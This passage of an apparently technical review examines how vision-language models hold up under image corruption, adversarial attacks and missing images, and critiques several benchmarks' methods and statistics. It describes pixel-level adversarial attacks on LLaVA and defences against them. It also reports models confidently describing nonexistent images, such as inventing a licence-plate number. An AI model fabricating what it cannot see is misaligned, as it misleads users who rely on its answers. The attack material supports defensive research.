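Zoom blur did the most harm. In matching images with captions, glass blur and brightness changes did the least. *VLM-RobustBench* later found glass blur among the most harmful changes, and *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (2024) ranked Gaussian noise as the most harmful. Such rankings depend on the task and on how strong each study made each corruption.

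Qiu and colleagues also found that models were more sensitive to image perturbations than to text perturbations. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. They compared 11 ways of adapting a pretrained model to a task, such as retraining all its weights or adding small trainable layers. At the highest severity, a fully retrained model kept 85% of its clean score under image corruptions on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, but only 74% under text corruptions. On GQA, a similar dataset, it kept 89% and 67%, respectively.

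The two results don't necessarily conflict. Three of Chen and colleagues' four datasets pair the image with a question or statement, and a garbled question can be impossible to answer. The same model kept only 68% of its score on captioning, which depends on the image alone. There is also no common scale for comparing a level of blur with a number of typing errors.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the test images with plain white ones. The models kept more than half of their clean scores on VQAv2, GQA and NLVR2, because some questions don't require the image. The NLVR2 result means little, though, because its statements are either true or false. Random guessing gets 50%, which is 68% of the fully retrained model's clean accuracy of 73%.

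*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMCBench, which covers more than 100 models and 29 image corruptions. It measures consistency instead of accuracy. For captioning, one score compares the corrupted image's caption with the clean image, and another compares it with the clean image's caption. The researchers warn that the second score can mislead, since a model that always writes the same poor caption looks perfectly consistent. Measuring consistency can also penalise sensible behaviour, as when MiniGPT-v2 came last in captioning because it tended not to caption corrupted images.

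### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models from four families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used 49 image alterations. Of these, 42 come in three severities and seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. Under each setting, every model answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly depend on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main results cover the nine models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

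The table shows how many points of MMBench accuracy each family lost on average. All rows are for the highest severity except the last.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
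| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Glass blur, lowest severity | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and that how bad a corrupted image looks is a poor guide to how much the corruption lowers a model's score. In their main example, mild glass blur lowers scores by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowers them by only 1.6. Strong JPEG compression lowers the scores of Qwen and InternVL by less than one point.

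Darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness makes it look almost black to a person, but leaves about 26 of the original 256 brightness levels. A network can amplify the differences between these levels more easily than it can move displaced pixels back into place, which makes the darkening result less surprising.

Unusually, glass blur does the most harm at its lowest setting in every family. It swaps neighbouring pixels and blurs the image, and the published settings vary only the width of the blur, from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swapping stays the same, a wider blur smooths over the displaced pixels, so the "low" setting may be the harshest of the three.

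The upsampling result also needs caution. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop in scores, 31 points on average, to artefacts of interpolation, the step that fills in the new pixels. But enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, whereas shrinking one to 15% of its width discards about 98% of its pixels and lowered scores by only about 7 points on average. The settings for upsampling give only a scale factor, which is 6 at the highest severity. If the program then crops the enlarged picture to its original size, only one thirty-sixth of the scene remains at that severity, which would explain the drop better than interpolation does.

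The apparent robustness to noise also depends on the settings. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C. The strongest shot noise gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of about 0.32 by the usual formula, and Gemma loses 12.9 points under it. Lee and colleagues, whose GLM-5.3 system showed no clear loss under moderate noise, also tried noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. On 1,550 MMMU-Pro questions that they had not used to choose this level, accuracy fell by 21.4 points, about as much as the images had added to it.

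Turning the image upside down lowers MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowers them by 10.1. Both lower scores more than most corruptions do at full strength. However, some of these errors may not be failures of vision, because the answer key stays the same when the image changes. Mirroring the image left to right, which lowers scores by 6.9 points, moves an object on the left to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. A model that correctly describes the altered image then gets the question wrong.

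Saxena and colleagues also found that a higher severity did not always produce a larger drop. Such reversals occurred in 30% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that the reversals reflect true model behaviour, since fixed random seeds make every run repeatable. But repeatable results still depend on which 532 questions happened to be chosen. If a corruption has no effect, its three drops fall in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as a reversal. About 61% of the drops on MMMU-Pro were at most one point, so many of the reversals probably come from corruptions with no measurable effect.

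### The patch hypothesis

Most VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder. Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the contents of its image patches, so the encoder produces vectors unlike any it learned to interpret. Noise, darkening and compression leave details in place, so the encoder can still extract them.

The idea fits the ranking, but they did not test it, and earlier results suggest that patches are not the whole explanation. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and has no patches of this kind, yet its two highest corruption errors on ImageNet-C were on glass blur (89) and elastic distortion (85).

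Researchers could train the same VLM twice on the same captioned images, once with a vision transformer and once with a convolutional encoder of similar accuracy. If patches are the cause, the convolutional version should lose much less performance under glass blur. An easier test needs only one model. Researchers could swap pixels only within patches, then swap them over the same distances across patch borders. If the damage depends only on how far the pixels move, the patch grid is not responsible.

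### Visual gain

A loss of two or three points means little until one knows how many points the image contributed. Saxena and colleagues therefore run every model once without images and define

visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image

share of visual gain lost = accuracy drop / visual gain

The second quantity, relative corruption error, is unrelated to ImageNet-C's relative mCE. It is 0% when the corruption does no harm and 100% when the model does no better than it would without the image.

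Two results from the benchmark show the difference this makes. The drop and the share lost are averages over all 133 settings:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench | Gemma-3-12B on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.2% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy without the image | 42.0% | 22.2% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 10.8 points |
| Average drop | 2.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Share of visual gain lost | 5.2% | 24.2% |

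The drops are practically equal, but Gemma loses almost a quarter of what the images gave it, and Qwen about a twentieth.

Across the nine models, visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Strong zoom blur lowers scores by about 12 points on MMBench, or about a quarter of the gain, and by about 9 points on MMMU-Pro, or about three-quarters of the gain. Comparing only the drops would make MMMU-Pro look less affected than MMBench.

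Visual gain also helps when comparing models of different sizes. On MMMU-Pro, the average drop rises from −0.5 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 0.5 for the 8B version and 2.1 for the 30B version. The larger models also have more to lose, since visual gain rises from 7.1 to 11.4 and 17.0 points. But the share of visual gain lost increases too, reaching 12.1% for the 30B version.

Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which works through each problem at length, scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images and loses 3.8 points on average. The ordinary version scores 35.2% and loses 0.5 points. Without knowing the reasoning model's visual gain, one can't tell whether it is less robust or just makes better use of the image.

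Saxena and colleagues also calculate mean corruption error (mCE), but it is less informative here. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE on MMBench is 62.9 relative to Gemma. On clean images, however, it makes 63.3% as many errors as Gemma (error rates of 9.3% and 14.7%), so its low mCE reflects its higher clean accuracy.

### Did corruption improve Qwen3-VL-4B?

On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's average share of visual gain lost was −6.8%, and its accuracy rose in 74% of the settings. Saxena and colleagues take this to mean that corruption improved the model's performance and that the model barely relies on the images.

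The improvement is too small to support the first claim, since 6.8% of 7.1 points is half a point. In an average setting, corruption turned about 13 of the 532 answers from right to wrong and about 15 from wrong to right. With 28 changed answers, chance alone produces differences of up to about ten answers in either direction, or nearly two percentage points.

Averaging over 133 settings doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every setting uses the same questions and the same clean run. If the model narrowly missed a few questions in that run, almost any slight change to the images could correct those answers. Most settings would then show a small improvement, even if corruption doesn't help in general.

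The second claim is better supported, but it follows from the small visual gain, and the negative drop adds no further support. The gain of 7.1 points is also uncertain. Its margin of error is about five points either way if the clean and no-image runs are treated as independent samples, and somewhat less if the model's answers in the two runs tend to agree. The shares are unstable because they are calculated by dividing by this gain.

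Saxena and colleagues call strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion "truly adversarial" because under each, Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than 100% of its visual gain, the improvement it got from having the image. Each lowered its score by 7.4 points, 0.3 points more than the gain. That difference amounts to one or two questions, so the altered images were about as useful as no image.

### Compressed models and training against corruption

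Developers often compress a VLM to run it on a phone or in a car, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Erol compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Both had answered the same 100 questions correctly with clean images. With Gaussian blur, both dropped three points to 97% (95% interval for the drop: 0 to 7 points).

Erol then ran the 16-bit version of the Qwen model on the same questions. It scored 97% with and without blur, and Erol infers from this that 4-bit storage makes the model more sensitive to blur. The choice of questions undermines this inference, because the 4-bit model had already answered all 100 correctly. Its score could only fall, whereas the 16-bit model's could also rise. On the blurred images, both versions scored 97%. A fair comparison would need many more than 100 questions, chosen without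 regard to either model's answers.

Training can reduce the accuracy a VLM loses when images are corrupted. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adds a training task of denoising the model's internal image representations. On GQA, noise at severity 5 lowered the accuracy of a LLaVA model with a CLIP encoder from 61.9% to 57.4%. With denoising training, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60.4%. The method improved results for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions on all 11 benchmarks tested. The original model's 4.5-point loss would be remarkably small for an image classifier under such strong noise. GQA may understate the effect of noise, because it is one of the datasets on which Chen and colleagues' models kept more than half of their score with a blank image.

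*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) also uses GQA, with three severities per corruption. The unmodified model's accuracy hardly depends on them:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59.3% | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| JPEG compression | 57.6% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 59.3% | 59.8% | 55.3% |
| Overexposure | 56.8% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Only the strongest blur noticeably lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose as overexposure got worse, which is more likely due to chance or differences between the question samples than to a benefit of overexposed photographs. The study also tested restoring the image features before the language model used them, which slightly lowered accuracy for noise and blur at severity 3. Adapting the later parts of the model to the corrupted features helped a little more consistently, but mostly by less than two points.

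### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial attacks are a much harder test than corruptions. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders and attacked the whole system. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 and used the language model's loss to choose the changes. The simpler of their two attacks, APGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The stronger one repeats APGD against several correct answers, then tries again on the images where the attack failed.

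The table shows average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each:

| Encoder | Clean | APGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
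| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the VLM | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

An adversarial attack can reduce accuracy to zero, which is worse than guessing, because it makes the image misleading. A corruption that only hides information would leave accuracy at roughly what it would be without the image.

FARE and Sim-CLIP fine-tune the pretrained CLIP encoder to resist attacks while keeping its output vectors close to the originals, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits the achievable robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L was instead trained from the start on attacked images and their captions at web scale, and the VLM was then trained to use its vectors. It is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so size can't explain its advantage over FARE and Sim-CLIP.

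The ImageNet-only encoder learned from labels rather than captions, and its VLM is the weakest of the robust ones, with and without an attack, which shows that adversarial training alone is not enough. To predict a VLM's robustness with little compute, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and tested classification under attack. Encoders that had learned from attacked images and captions did well on this test, and their VLMs were later among the most robust.

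Robust encoders seem to lose fine detail. On TextVQA, where models have to read text in photographs, clean accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G.

Adversarial training can also start later, when the VLM learns to follow instructions. This raised accuracy under the stronger attack by 4.3 points when the image encoder was AdvXLCLIP-L. With ordinary CLIP, accuracy under that attack stayed at zero, and clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for image vectors that an attacker can change almost arbitrarily. Even with the robust encoder, the training worked best when the encoder stayed frozen.

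Malik and colleagues defended the ordinary model by adding random noise to the attacked images. This raised its accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise moved the vectors of the attacked images closer to those of the clean ones, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence also worked against an attacker who anticipated it and averaged over many noisy copies, but the researchers caution that it would not hold against one with full knowledge who adapts to it.

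### Video and proprietary models

*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) applies 12 corruptions to video and tests 23 open models. An obstruction on the glass in front of the camera caused the largest drop in accuracy for every model, and defocus caused the second largest for 22. For 11 of the 12 corruptions, the average drop was largest on the most basic questions, and for all 12 it was smallest on the questions that need the most reasoning. Accuracy on those questions was already lower before corruption and had less room to fall, so the smaller drop doesn't show that reasoning protects against poor images.

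Most of these benchmarks cover only open models, but in a later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The main findings did not change. Scores fell by about 8 points under mild glass blur and by up to 34 under upsampling.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) includes newer proprietary models and asks each model to predict how much accuracy it will lose as images get worse. Under blur and occlusion, most of the open models overestimated the drop, often predicting zero accuracy, although guessing on multiple-choice questions keeps accuracy well above that. Proprietary models predicted their losses better, but the average drop of the open models predicted a proprietary model's loss at least as well as that model's own estimate did.

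## When the question can be answered without seeing the image well

A VLM may keep its accuracy on noisy images because the questions don't require a clear view of them. It may be able to guess the answer from the question and its general knowledge (its language prior), or it may need only the gist of the image, such as the kind of place and the largest objects.

Language priors have been a problem in visual question answering since its early datasets. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, recount how Yash Goyal and colleagues found in 2017 that models trained on the VQA v1 dataset could answer correctly from the question alone. Their balanced dataset, VQA v2, pairs a question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right. In 2018, Aishwarya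 Agrawal and colleagues penalized guessing in another way, by making the common answers differ between the training and test questions.

Balancing limits the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it. A model that scores 75% with images and 50% without them keeps two-thirds of its accuracy when it can't see the image. This may partly explain why models in Chen and colleagues' test kept more than half of their clean scores on VQAv2 when given plain white images.

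### Benchmark scores without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. It used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three from medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA). Each model answered the questions once with the images or video frames and once without, and the prompt did not mention that they were missing. The "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

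The models often respond as if they can see an image that is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as a request to read a licence plate. On average, the models confidently described the imaginary image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas plate number. Such an invented answer is unlikely to be right, but a benchmark question and its answer options often suggest what the image probably shows.

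Accuracy without images also depends on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without this warning in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. They suspect the warning makes the model more cautious, so that it stops using patterns in the questions that people can't easily spot. Whatever the cause, a no-image baseline that tells the model the image is missing and asks for a guess may underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

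Some of the accuracy may come from memorization. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it learned something about these public tests during training.

### How chance affects the mirage score

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as if they came from the text. A model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 62.5% on yes/no questions but only 12.5% on questions with ten options. To correct for this, one can subtract the chance level c from both accuracies:

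corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without, for a mirage score of 75%. The corrected share depends on the number of options:

| Answer options | Chance level | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes/no) | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 64% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 71% |

Correcting for chance cuts the score by more than half on yes/no questions but hardly changes it on ten-option questions. VQA-RAD, as used in *Mirage*, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so chance probably accounts for much of the score on it.

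For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also list how many questions the models answered correctly without images. The next table uses these counts and assumes four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro, as described in *Mirage*, and five for the other two.

| Model and benchmark | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
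| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Even after the correction, these models get between a quarter and more than half of their above-chance accuracy from text alone. But the counts conflict with the claim in *Mirage* that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

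Chance also affects B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose as a remedy. It removes every question that at least one of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 77% of MicroVQA and 75% of MMMU-Pro. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of five-option questions and on 58% of four-option questions. B-Clean would therefore remove many of these questions even if the text contained no clues to the answers.

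On the 240 MicroVQA questions left after filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, slightly below chance. The filter may tend to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

### A chest X-ray test without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do on a benchmark using only its text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On a held-out part of ReXVQA, the model outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

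The small model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test. Its success shows that the questions and answer options contain patterns that reveal many answers, but it doesn't show that the larger models used them. Such patterns are a serious problem for noise tests, because a VLM fine-tuned on such a dataset could keep a high score even if noise completely hid the X-rays.

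### Noise and missing image tokens on POPE

Removing the image entirely is a crude test. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) removed or degraded it in stages. The paper's main benchmark was POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. It used 300 of the POPE questions, and the answer to 149 of them was "yes".

The researchers first deleted image tokens, the vectors that the vision branch passes to the language model. Deleting a random 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them present.

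The models may still use information from the whole picture after three-quarters of the tokens are deleted, because each token leaving the encoder can contain information from many parts of the image, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that tokens from different regions become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers. The remaining quarter may therefore hold most of the information that was in the deleted tokens, at least for questions about whole objects.

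A second experiment changed the image itself. The results table calls the change "blur", but it is a blend with random noise:

new image = (1 − p) × original + p × noise

At p = 0.5, the photograph keeps half its contrast and noise makes up the rest. If the noise values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.29, and the blend has the same ratio of picture to noise as the original photograph with noise of that standard deviation added. This is slightly above the 0.26 of ImageNet-C's severity 4. At p = 0.75, the equivalent standard deviation is 0.87, more than twice that of severity 5.

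The table shows accuracy on POPE. The last two columns give the share of visual gain lost, the measure that VLM-RobustBench uses, with a black image as the baseline.

| Model | Clean | Half noise | Three-quarters noise | Black image | Lost at half | Lost at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 7% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 9% | 50% |
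| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 15% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 43% | 108% |

Lan and colleagues argue that if accuracy depends on fine visual detail, it should fall in proportion to the damage to the image, and that it falls less than this. But a person can recognise a car through heavy grain, so a small loss at half noise doesn't show that a model ignores the image. At three-quarters noise, most of the models lose about half or more of their visual gain, so their insensitivity to noise has limits.

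The average accuracy also doesn't show how many objects the models miss. In a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, Qwen3-VL-8B found 95% of the objects present in clean images, 84% at half noise and 46% at three-quarters noise. For absent objects, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 93%. Noise mostly made it overlook objects, and because "no" is the right answer to half of the questions, its overall accuracy fell much less than the share of present objects it found.

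On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B and several other models answered "no" to every question when given a black image. Those answers correctly describe a black image, but they score 50%. The black-image result is therefore a good measure of chance, but not of what the models could guess from the text.

At three-quarters noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma did so for 78%, which lowered their accuracy to 15% and 13%. "Unknown" is a sensible answer for a picture that is mostly noise, but it counts as an error in the accuracy score. Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it.

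On other benchmarks, the effect of noise varied with the type of question. At three-quarters noise, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 45% of its visual gain on A-OKVQA, whose questions also draw on world knowledge, but only 25% on MME, a broad yes/no test. On AMBER, models describe a picture in their own words. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 47.6% of the listed content with clean images, 42.6% at three-quarters noise and 13.4% with a black image. It lost only about 15% of its visual gain, perhaps because it could choose what to mention and kept to the most obvious objects. A POPE question instead asks about one particular object, which noise may have hidden.

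### Removing the object in question

Lan and colleagues next took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and removed only the object. They either blacked out its exact pixels or covered the whole rectangle around it. In 117 photographs, they used an image-editing model to replace it with an unrelated object and checked the results by hand. The table shows how often the models still answered "yes":

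| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The high rates in the second column are weak evidence that models ignore the object. Blacking out only the dog's pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a model that recognises the outline is using the image. A black rectangle removes the outline, but it doesn't show that the object is gone. If a rectangle covers the space in front of a computer screen, a model can reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether there is a keyboard.

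When the object is replaced, the picture shows something else in its place, so a "yes" can't be justified in the same way. The models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the surroundings influenced them more than what was visible at the spot. Qwen3-VL-8B makes this error far less often than its results with black rectangles would suggest, so a visible replacement changes many of its answers.

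The models' probabilities reveal effects that the answers alone do not. Lan and colleagues calculated the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

for the first word of the answer. A model that has to choose between the two words says "yes" whenever Δ is above zero, however small it is.

| Image | Average margin | Odds of "yes" at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 |
| Object blacked out | 2.20 | 9 to 1 |
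| Rectangle blacked out | 1.14 | 3 to 1 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 3 to 1 |
| Black image | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 |

Blacking out the object reduced the margin in 86% of cases, yet most answers stayed the same. Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero, so margins can shrink a lot without affecting it. The same could happen under mild noise. Margins on noisy images would be more sensitive than accuracy, so detecting a small effect would take fewer questions.

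### Questions that collapse without the image

On other tests, models answer few questions correctly without the image. Singla and colleagues collected 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks, including ChartQA, TextVQA and GQA. Six open models answered between 40% and 69% of the original questions correctly with the images, and between 5% and 9% without them.

The marking method helps explain why the second figure is so low. A language model, Qwen3-14B, compared each answer with the correct one, so models could not earn the usual 20% or 25% by choosing at random among a few listed options. Replying that they couldn't see an image also counted as an error. In *Mirage*, most prompts required the models to select exactly one option.

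Singla and colleagues ran the test without images only on the six open models, so their conclusion that text alone can't answer these questions is slightly too strong. Frontier models with more general knowledge might guess better.

The benchmark's main purpose was to vary the wording while keeping the images the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based three on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and the fourth on the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B answered 69.3% of the original questions correctly but only 42.0% of those based on the image alone. Singla and colleagues see this drop as a first sign that the new questions resist textual shortcuts. But Qwen3.5-9B could answer only 8.7% of the original questions without an image, so losing textual clues can hardly explain a 27-point drop. Most of the drop is probably due to harder questions. Human reviewers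 had to correct 43% of the answers Gemini proposed for this set.

Further training on these questions helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, although its vision encoder stayed frozen. On questions from other sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the training set. Singla and colleagues attribute this to less reliance on text. Running the model without images before and after training would test this explanation.

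### What a glimpse is enough for

A question can depend on the image without requiring a good view of it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much people can answer from a brief look. They drew 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to a choice between the correct answer and one wrong one. Without the images, the 20 models they tested scored between 49% and 60%, so the text alone raised scores at most ten points above the 50% expected from guessing.

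People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image. The last column of the table is the accuracy above chance divided by that of the best condition.

| Viewing condition | Accuracy | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question afterwards | 66.9% | 55% |
| 80 ms, question first | 68.7% | 60% |
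| Own pace, question afterwards | 75.8% | 83% |
| Own pace, question first | 81.0% | 100% |

People who glimpsed an image without knowing what to look for got more than half of the benefit of a careful search. The share varies widely between benchmarks. On V*, which asks about small details in large pictures, people scored 48.0% after a glimpse, no better than chance, and 60.6% in the best condition. On Winoground, which tests whether a caption describes the picture correctly, they scored 66.5% after a glimpse and 87.5% in the best condition.

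Kang and colleagues ran a comparable test on a model, lowering the image resolution for Qwen2.5-7B until it had 16 image tokens instead of 1,280. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Chance is 50%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy with just over 1% of the tokens, and a very coarse image is evidently enough for many benchmark questions.

This makes low sensitivity to noise less surprising. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel mostly cancels out over large areas, as it did for the day-and-night classifier, so it damages small details far more than the gist. The human answers in *HumanVQA* would allow a direct check of this explanation. If gist is the reason noise does little harm, models should lose much less accuracy on questions that people can answer after a glimpse than on questions that require a search.

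### Pictures that contradict common sense

If language priors supply many of the answers, models should do worse when the picture contradicts those priors. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* with ContraSense, a benchmark of generated pictures such as a black banana or a cat towering over a city. Human reviewers removed or corrected pictures and questions that did not match, and questions whose wording gave away the answer. The researchers also generated pictures of ordinary scenes for comparison.

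With every picture replaced by noise, eight models still averaged more than 95% on one type of question from the ordinary set. They did far worse on the type taken from ContraSense, which asked what was odd in the picture. A benchmark that used the ordinary questions could therefore report almost perfect robustness even if every image were pure noise.

With the real pictures, the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.0% on ContraSense and 86.1% on the ordinary set. People scored 96.0% on ContraSense. The models tested are now old, and the scoring makes the gap look larger than it would in per-question accuracy. Each picture comes with six questions and counts as correct only if all six answers are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 92% of single questions right would score about 61% (0.92⁶), and 97.5% would be enough for the 86% score on the ordinary set.

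The gap between the two sets may also have a visual cause. Ordinary photographs include few burning ice cubes, so an encoder trained mostly on such photographs may represent them poorly, even if the language model makes full use of the image.

### Why the studies disagree

Without an image, models retain from about one-eighth of their accuracy (Qwen3.5-9B in Singla and colleagues' test) to nearly all of it (some medical benchmarks in *Mirage*). Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing removes some of this difference.

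| Test and model | Answer format | With image | Without image | Above chance without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes or no | 97% | 50% | 0 points |
| HumanVQA, 20 models | Two options | 57–94% | 49–60% | up to 10 points |
| Original questions of Singla and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Free answer | 69.3% | 8.7% | about 9 points |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | Four options | 89% | 47% | 22 points |
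| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | Four options | 76.0% | 47.9% | 23 points |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | Five options | 61.5% | 43.8% | 24 points |
| Ordinary set of Lin and colleagues, eight models | Five options | – | over 95% | over 75 points |

The "Without image" scores differ widely across the first three rows, but the text adds ten points or less in each. It adds more in the other four because their questions reveal more about the answer. A question about treatment or the design of an experiment often describes the case in words, and some of the answer options are implausible to anyone who knows the field, while a question about whether a photograph contains a bicycle has no such clues.

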